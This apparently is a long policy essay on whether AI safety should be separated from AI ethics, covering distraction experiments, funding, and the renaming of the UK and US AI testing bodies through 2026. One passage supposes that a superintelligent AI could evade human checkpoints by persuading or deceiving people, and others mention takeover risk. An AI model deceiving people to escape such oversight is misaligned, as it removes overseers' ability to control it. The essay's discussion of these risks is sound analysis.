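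Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential threats from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

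Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with people who read nothing. The P-value in brackets is roughly the chance of seeing a change that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

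| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only result that favours the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not find the same fall. It was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one, but the overall pattern is still no effect or a small rise in concern. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause immediate harms.

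This is good evidence against the idea that frightening stories make people forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because someone can rate both harms nine out of ten, while a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes by impact and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI. Those questions come closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

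The 2024 experiments also date from a time when catastrophic risk persuaded few people, and a threat that people hardly believe in can't distract them much. In tests with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. That may be changing. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) first tried a message that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The firm then replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the new version was much more persuasive. If catastrophic risk now seems real to more people, someone should repeat the experiments.

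### Search interest, grants and laws

The total amount of attention is not necessarily fixed. Häggström points out that interest in one field can make people care more about the wider subject, which may also increase interest in a neighbouring field. He mentions two early attempts to test whether this happens.

One was a survey experiment by Friedrich in 2023 with only 82 people. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias, and they gave somewhat more support to policies against it. The other was Erich Grunewald's review, also from 2023, of what happened to AI ethics after extinction became a news story that spring. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked at several kinds of evidence:

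- **Search interest.** A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other effects were too small to tell from zero.
- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021.
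- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects close to existential risk.

AI ethics seems to have gained attention and money that year. But ChatGPT had made all AI issues more prominent, so the field might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. The review also covers only a few months, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

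Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction claim premise by premise and conclude that it is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They list the ways talk of extinction supposedly distracts, then ask whether each is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. For instance, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise better than fear of extinction does. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophic risk, and signed several bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald for much of their evidence about attention and funding, so the two reviews shouldn't count as independent.

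They acknowledge some trade-offs. A developer worried about present harms might work on removing bias and abuse from the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

More recent figures look worse for AI ethics, including Silva's count of conference papers and the gap between British grants for fairness and for alignment. But these figures don't show where the effort spent on AI safety would have gone otherwise. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction might have paid for pandemic prevention, and would probably never have funded an audit of hiring software.

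Competition for people is more plausible, because a doctoral student can write only one thesis. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says there is no shortage of students. If the students who now choose safety would otherwise have studied fairness, ethics has lost them, but nobody appears to have asked them what they would have studied instead.

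The distraction claim is therefore poorly supported as a claim about what the public worries about, and unsettled as a claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes much the same view. It contrasts the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas overlook documented harms, and it treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

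### How to test separation itself

All of this research is about the effects of discussing catastrophic risk. A person can hear that AI might kill everyone without concluding that biased lending doesn't matter, and none of the headlines in the experiments described discrimination as someone else's concern. A group that announces a separation suggests that it is. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about future systems and "explicitly downplaying current harms", which is close to what public disavowal would do.

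An experiment could test this directly. Everyone would read a short statement from the same fictional organisation asking for tests of whether AI models can help make biological weapons. The researchers would randomly give each participant one of four versions:

1. The request alone.
2. The request, plus a sentence saying that discrimination by AI is serious and that the organisation supports a named group working on it.
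3. The request, plus a sentence saying that discrimination is outside the organisation's remit.
4. The request, plus a sentence saying that work on discrimination is a political project and has nothing to do with safety.

Participants would then divide a fixed sum among weapons testing, audits for discrimination and a cause unrelated to AI, so that a gain for one kind of AI work would not have to come from the other. They would also say whether they supported a specific bill against biased hiring software, and whether they would sign a letter alongside the organisation. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

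The researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. If the third version reduced public support for work on present harms no more than the first, a narrower remit would appear not to reduce that support, regardless of the fourth version's effect. A smaller study of legislative staff and foundation officers would be harder to arrange but more useful, since they control the budgets that the critics are worried about.

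### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a broad field

Separation might be a bad way to organise research even if it distracted nobody. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On this definition, work on bias and privacy is as much a part of the field as work on bioterrorism. They contrast this with a view they call the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field is mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems.

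They ask which definition would do more to reduce harm if the whole research community followed it. Under the broad definition, funders would rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments would consult anyone who knows how to prevent it. A community devoted to future catastrophe would automatically give some useful projects low priority and fail to consult some useful experts. That may make it worse even at preventing catastrophes, because people who study how technology works within society could have ideas that help prevent both catastrophes and other harms.

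The separation also creates a gatekeeping problem. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Two teams could run much the same experiment, but a community focused only on catastrophic risk would count it as safety research only for the team that described its results as a lesson about future systems. Only researchers who already share the field's outlook think to add that description.

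Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn of "safety-washing". If safety means only future catastrophe, a company can talk about it sincerely and at length while resisting rules on the products it sells today. SB 1047 is some evidence against this, since business groups fought the bill even though it covered only catastrophic harms.

The obvious worry about their proposal is that catastrophic risk would lose priority. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. If work on catastrophic risk prevents more harm than other work, a community that judges by merit will still choose that work. They suspect it won't turn out that way, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

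The argument for a broad community depends on two assumptions. It favours that community partly by assuming that projects would be chosen on merit alone, which real funders find hard to do when one project might prevent a plague in ten years and another would help loan applicants next month. It also assumes that the choice is between whole communities, but a single institute that studies only weapons and loss of control excludes nobody from the field as long as other institutes exist. The argument is therefore much stronger against redefining "AI safety" for everyone, or against a large funder that refuses all other work, than against one organisation with a narrow remit.

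Philosophical arguments about the best definition of AI safety also leave out politics. Suppose a broad body would prevent more harm than a narrow one, but a hostile government is more likely to close it. If the narrow body did 80% as much good, it would come out ahead only if it were more than 1.25 times as likely to survive (1 ÷ 0.8). If the broad body had a 60% chance of surviving, the narrow one would need a chance above 75%. Whether separation provides that much protection is a factual question that these arguments can't answer.

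Merging the fields wouldn't satisfy every critic either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that accountability proposals are mainly meant to secure justice for people AI systems have harmed, which they treat as a different goal from preventing harm. A man arrested because of a false match, for example, needs a lawyer and a court more than a better definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also place many questions about power and legitimacy outside safety.

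### Scale, neglect and the division of labour

The usual reply to the charge is that a catastrophe would be far worse than anything AI is doing now. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, as saying that discrimination needs urgent attention but that he considers being replaced by digital intelligence a more serious threat.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs everything else. They note that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so improbable.

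The comparison is unfair because the argument doesn't need an infinite loss or a tiny probability. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Even if the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be 8 million deaths. Richards and colleagues think the real probability is very low, partly because AI still depends on people for power and hardware, which gives people many chances to step in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might get past most of those checkpoints by persuading or deceiving people. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely catastrophe is, and calling either one a distraction won't resolve that.

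The value of funding a project also depends on how much the project would reduce the harm. If a grant lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, but nobody can measure a change that small or be sure that the grant didn't raise the risk instead. Someone who corrects a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients can count the extra referrals. A large enough catastrophe may still justify the uncertain project, but anyone making that case has to explain how the project would help.

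The scale of a catastrophic risk doesn't cancel what people are already owed, either. A government may reasonably spend its next million on preventing pandemics instead of auditing software, but it can't use pandemic risk as a reason to withhold compensation from someone it wrongly arrested. The claim about justice is strongest in cases like this, but separating safety from ethics does little to threaten such compensation unless the body that separates them was responsible for providing it.

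Another reply is that few people work on catastrophic risk, so each additional person matters more. That was persuasive when the field was tiny, but fairness research may now be more neglected, judging by paper counts and British grants. Some subjects within safety research probably still have very few people, so anyone making this argument needs to specify the subject.

The most practical reply is division of labour. Nobody accuses a cancer charity of abandoning people with heart disease, and it can specialise in good conscience because heart charities exist and have money. In Britain, however, when the UK institute set bias aside, no team in the department took it over as a main task. An organisation that defends a narrow remit this way should be able to name who is doing the work it leaves out.

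### Scorn for work on extinction

Some people worried about extinction think the charge is aimed at the wrong side. Yudkowsky, for example, complained to Albergotti about scornful bias researchers. If those researchers would be glad to see work on catastrophe disappear, they have little standing to complain about being left out of it.

Häggström had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all the demands for silence he found came from AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to ethicists' work, but they were annoyed at being told that their own work was harmful and should stop.

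Häggström says openly that he sympathises with the safety side, and people tend to be polite about their rivals when speaking to a friend. The imbalance also has an innocent explanation, which is that people who believe a better-funded field is crowding them out will complain, while people in that field have no reason to. If money and students keep moving towards safety, the complaints from ethics researchers will probably continue even if everyone becomes more polite.

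The scorn is a fair reason to doubt some alliances, since a coalition is hard to run when half its members think the other half's subject is imaginary. But it doesn't answer the charge that present harms are being discarded. The people whom a biased system turns down for a job or a loan had no part in the dispute, and they are harmed just as much however rude the researchers were.

### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

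All of these arguments depend on present harms being separate from catastrophic risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this by distinguishing "decisive" existential risk, a sudden disaster such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. If she is right, people who set aside present harms to focus on catastrophe are neglecting one of its possible causes.

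*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that the harms existing AI does to people today can also make other existential risks worse. For example, a public that has stopped believing anything it reads online would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that some feared catastrophes, such as AI permanently disempowering people by undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that researchers already study.

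The idea is plausible, but almost any harm weakens society a little, so a determined advocate could use it to connect every harm to collapse. Swoboda and colleagues raise a similar objection to the view that human weakness lies behind all existential risk from AI. If every counterexample turns out to involve human weakness, the view is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The 2022 paper describes itself as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely its proposed mechanisms are. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether a million pounds spent on content moderation lowers the risk of catastrophe more than a million spent on testing AI models for weapons capabilities.

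A more useful version would consist of three questions about each harm. Is there a specific route from it to mass death or loss of control? Does the harm grow as AI spreads, or do courts, customers and engineers tend to contain it? Would reducing it make such a catastrophe noticeably less likely?

Large-scale manipulation of voters and surveillance that could make a dictatorship permanent are both standard subjects in AI ethics, and both could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Discrimination in hiring is a harder case. It can deepen resentment and distrust, but it would lead to catastrophe only through a long chain of other causes. A picture of George Washington with the wrong skin colour has no apparent way of leading to one.

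The accumulative account therefore succeeds as an argument against assigning everything called "ethics" to someone else, but it still allows a separation decided harm by harm. The UK institute's 2025 research agenda is fairly close to the separation that would result from these questions, since it kept manipulation and left out biased outputs.

Advocates for work on present harms have reason to be careful about arguing that discrimination matters because it might help to end civilisation. A funder who accepted that reason would stop paying once better estimates showed that discrimination added little to the risk.

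## What happened to public bodies after they were renamed

People who accept the costs of separation usually do so for political protection, meaning a lower chance that a body loses money, staff, independence or authority because a governing party dislikes it. Two government bodies that test AI models dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, the UK institute in February and the US centre in June. Later events at both bodies give some idea of how much protection a new name provides.

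Neither body can compel a company to do anything, so "authority" here means how much access companies give a body and whether officials act on its findings. "Independence" means a body can reach and publish results without a politician's approval.

### The US centre's first year under its new name

The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration, before the centre was renamed (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

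Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive about the change. In a statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, and credited support from both parties and from industry.

Carson was closer to the truth for most of the following year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre kept testing models, published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, though it had been expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

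The centre remained involved in arguments about content after it was renamed. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, pointed out in a letter to Lutnick that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results as appropriate. The centre was now checking chatbots' answers for political slant, soon after its parent agency had deleted "AI fairness" from its research agreements. This work was less controversial at home because both American parties distrust Beijing.

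The centre's funding changed little after the renaming. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for it, the same ceiling Chuck Schumer announced for its founding in 2024. Goldman mentions that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the centre underfunded. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

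### A director gone in four days

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He left within days, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post as reporting that officials were concerned he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, says the White House acted once it realised where he had worked.

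The Commerce Department gave a milder account, which Mitchell published on the day Burns left. The department said Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when it chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a department can "move in a different direction" after a call from the White House. Unnamed officials also told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, which suggests that someone outside the department objected. Neither account includes a complaint about bias research, content moderation or the centre's old name.

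### New agreements, then silence

The centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. In May it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, a clear gain in access. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the new agreements and gave no reason.

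On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release. The order also called for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability, and gave that job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). It did not give the job to the US centre, and some officials thought it handed a new group work the centre was already doing.

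Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, links the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing in private.

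Some secrecy can reasonably be defended, since attackers could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to choose a model. But politicians in both parties objected to the secrecy. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish where possible, and praised its public work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August Khanna asked why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on Chinese propaganda, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own plan.

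The centre has continued to publish some work. In July it and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model. The chemistry test that FedScoop covered came out in October, and in November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. But the centre has mostly stopped publishing verdicts on particular models, especially American ones, though these verdicts are what an outsider would most want to read.

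### The second new name and the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official told reporters that his appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. None had followed by November. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, also became the centre's acting director.

On 29 September Trump ordered every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its documents and websites, as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By mid-October the centre had been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of that order rather than anything to do with its work.

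Who the centre's staff answered to mattered more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

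The Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 8 November 2026). Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its regular allocation was still $10 million a year.

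The table scores these events on the four measures. A dash means no visible effect.

| Event | Money | Staff | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: first renaming | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 funding, including the loan | Up | – | – | – |
| April 2026: Burns removed | – | Down | Down, on the Post's account | – |
| May: agreements with three companies | – | – | – | Up |
| 2 June: executive order | – | – | – | Down |
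| June: order to stop publishing reviews | – | – | Down | – |
| July: Fall resigns | – | Down | – | – |
| Autumn: second renaming | – | – | – | – |
| October and November: White House oversight | – | Unclear | Down | Unclear |

The scores are rough, and losing a director is not equivalent to losing a web page. Still, nearly all the losses occurred between April and November 2026, long after the centre had dropped "Safety" from its name. The centre survived and kept its budget, but it lost much of its independence.

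The centre also kept good people. When Transformer described it in mid-2026, Paul Christiano was still its "head of AI safety", though the centre's name no longer included the word "safety". His work on learning from human choices underlies much harmlessness training.

### Why the White House turned to testing

The administration that renamed the centre took office opposed to Biden's oversight of AI, but by May 2026 it was considering similar oversight. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the government might set out a process in which companies release new models only "after they've been proven safe", like a drug. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change a "180". She also worried that evaluations could become another political tool.

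The technology had changed. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the company at first gave only about 40 organisations access to it. Goldman attributes the White House's change of mind to Mythos and to wider fears about hacking and misuse, and notes that officials spoke much more about immediate threats to national security than about ethics or extinction.

This supports one part of the case for separation. Officials who had dismissed "AI safety" took a dangerous capability seriously once they saw it as a security problem. People who spent 2025 trying to keep testing for cyberattacks and weapons separate from disputes about bias could feel that events in 2026 had proved them right.

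But this attention to the subject largely bypassed the centre. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, the centre's director reportedly received a technical briefing, and his staff seem to have tested one model days earlier. Transformer concludes that the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president and that the tests had little influence on it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the rivalries, including one between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing.

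Treating catastrophic risk as a security matter may protect the work by taking it away from the people who were doing it in public. Governments already have security agencies, which have far more money and standing than a small office in a standards agency and prefer to work in secret. Moving the work to them may be acceptable to someone who cares only that a competent team tests the models, but it is a large loss for someone who wants outside researchers to be able to check the results.

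### The UK institute since February 2025

The UK institute has done much better on most of the four measures.

It has almost six times the US centre's funding by Transformer's count, or about eight times by the Associated Press's. The two estimates roughly agree if the first includes the American loan and the second leaves it out, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. It also has more than three times the staff.

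That gap can't be attributed to the new name because it began before the change. In 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, when the American body had no budget. A fair test would compare the institute's money and staff before and after February 2025, allowing for any growth ministers had already planned.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but companies and officials seem to use its work. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the Americans found. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation.

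Independence is harder to judge. When Transformer described the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. If reporting to the White House is a concern, these ties to government are too. The British staff, however, have kept publishing. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute released results on the hacking ability of two models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute was still issuing technical guidance in October, three months after the government closed the department it had belonged to.

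The institute prospered after it narrowed its remit and took a name that suits a security agency, and an advocate of separation could fairly cite this. The new name may also have made it easier to run a joint test with an American partner that had dropped "Safety" from its own name, although nobody involved appears to have said so. But it is hard to tell whether the changes protected the institute, because nobody was trying to close it. The Conservatives founded it, and Labour, which could have cut its budget, instead renamed it seven months after winning an election.

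### An office that changed its name and closed anyway

The Global Engagement Center, founded in the US State Department in 2016, tracked and countered foreign propaganda and disinformation. It came under political attack over its work on content. Many Republicans believed that it had helped to suppress conservative speech in the United States, partly by funding an organisation that rated news sites for disinformation risk. Congress let the centre's legal authority expire in December 2024.

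The department then moved some of its staff and work into a smaller office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. In April 2025, less than four months later, the new Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, closed that office too. In his announcement, he used both its old and new names and accused it of having censored Americans.

This is some of the best evidence for the fear behind separation. The State Department office that worked on false content has closed, while the two bodies that test for weapons and hacking risks are still open. Anyone running a testing body in early 2025 could have concluded from that closure that being associated with disinformation work was dangerous.

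It is also strong evidence that a new name alone does little. Rubio objected to what the office did and what he believed it had done, and the renaming changed neither. Who chooses the name probably matters too. Officials of the outgoing administration reorganised the State Department's office, so its critics saw the new title as a way of hiding. Lutnick renamed the US centre himself, which let him keep it and tell his supporters that he had ended something.

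### How much the names explain

That last point is the best argument that the US centre's first renaming protected it. An administration that had spent months attacking "AI safety" could not easily have kept a body called the AI Safety Institute. Under the new name, the team stayed together through the second half of 2025, when few people in the White House cared about testing, and it had a record of evaluations when Mythos arrived. If the centre gave up only the word "safety", that looks like a small loss in comparison.

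However, the decision to keep the centre may have led to the new name, rather than the reverse. Lutnick could have closed the centre, and he presumably decided to keep it before he decided what to call it. He had other reasons to keep it, since companies liked having a single office to deal with, members of both parties supported it, and the administration wanted someone to examine Chinese models. On this view, the new name was a sign that the centre was already safe for the moment, and did not help to protect it.

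The centre's survival is only weak evidence that its name mattered. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the name mattered, and that the centre had an 80% chance of surviving if the name mattered and a 50% chance if it didn't. Learning that the centre survived should raise their confidence that the name mattered from 50% to about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3). These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similarly small change.

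The losses of 2026 are easier to explain, and almost none of them resulted from the bodies' names. Burns left either because of his former employer or because the department preferred someone else. The reports stopped because officials were worried about security and other agencies had taken over part of the work. The White House wanted the centre's leaders closer because it found coordination difficult. A body with no connection to AI ethics could have suffered all of these losses, though they might have come sooner to one still called the AI Safety Institute. Dropping a contested subject removes one reason for a government to attack a body, but the government can still act on others.

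Neither body narrowed its remit to catastrophic risk and then faced a hostile government. The US centre never narrowed its remit that way, and the UK institute, which set bias aside, had a friendly government throughout.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a similar body that kept both its name and its remit under the same administration. If the US government had had two such institutes in 2025, and one had kept calling itself a safety institute and studying discrimination, researchers could learn a lot about what the other had gained by comparing them. Institutes abroad are a poor substitute because, although Canada and Japan both founded bodies with "Safety" in their names in 2024, neither country has since elected a government that campaigned against the word.

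A name is also easy to change again, as the centre's staff learned in September. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. That would make it harder for a hostile Commerce Secretary to abolish the centre quietly, but it would not make the centre permanent. The State Department's first office also had a basis in law, which Congress allowed to expire.

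## Whether opponents respect the distinction

Dropping a contested subject protects an organisation's remaining work only if hostile politicians care which subject it works on. If they object to work on catastrophic risk for other reasons, or lump it together with work on bias, the organisation has given up part of its work without protecting the rest. American conservatives, especially the second Trump administration, left a good record of their objections between 2023 and 2026.

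### How "woke AI" came to cover military limits

The complaint began with what chatbots wrote about politicians. In January 2023 the conservative magazine National Review accused ChatGPT of leaning left, and other users soon posted examples. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) describes one in which the chatbot refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities, saying it didn't produce partisan content, but praised Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". In a follow-up, National Review (2023) mocked people who replied that the bias didn't exist, didn't matter or was a good thing. At this stage the charge was unequal treatment, which is also a standard subject in AI ethics.

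The Gemini pictures of 2024 made the charge of "woke AI" famous, and Trump gave it an official definition in his July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main danger, and defines DEI in AI as distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model depicts people, building in ideas such as systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. One of its examples is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

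That definition doesn't cover tests of whether models help with pathogens, or research on loss of control. The order also directed officials to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. Someone who had separated the two kinds of work by the summer of 2025 could have been relieved to read it.

Trump's supporters already used the term more loosely. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), they complained that safety guardrails censored conservative views. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, said that most of the supposedly woke answers conservatives had cited were refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. Someone who resents a model's refusal to write a racist joke as an expression of the company's politics may see a refusal to help with a weapon the same way.

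Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth paired the two in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said "gone are the days of equitable AI" and, a few sentences later, that his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon's new AI strategy, published the same day, paired them in a similar way. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it banned models with DEI-related "ideological 'tuning'" and required that, within 180 days, AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The first rule is about what a model says, while the second stops a supplier from setting its own limits on how the military uses the model.

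By February, Hegseth and other officials were using "woke AI" to describe Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude. Experts told NPR that officials seemed to apply the term both to liberal bias in chatbots and to any safety protection on powerful AI (*Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns*, Michigan Public, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It cleared Anthropic for classified work before the other three. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that January that his main fear was "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", meaning that a handful of people could run a drone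 army without anyone else's cooperation.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, to force the company to cooperate under a 1950s emergency law, and to declare it a "supply chain risk". The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be unlikely to force a company to supply something that endangered government systems.

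Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, note that governments usually reserve this label for foreign adversaries. Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" and, in a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, a "radical left, woke company". On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

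Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The judge found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

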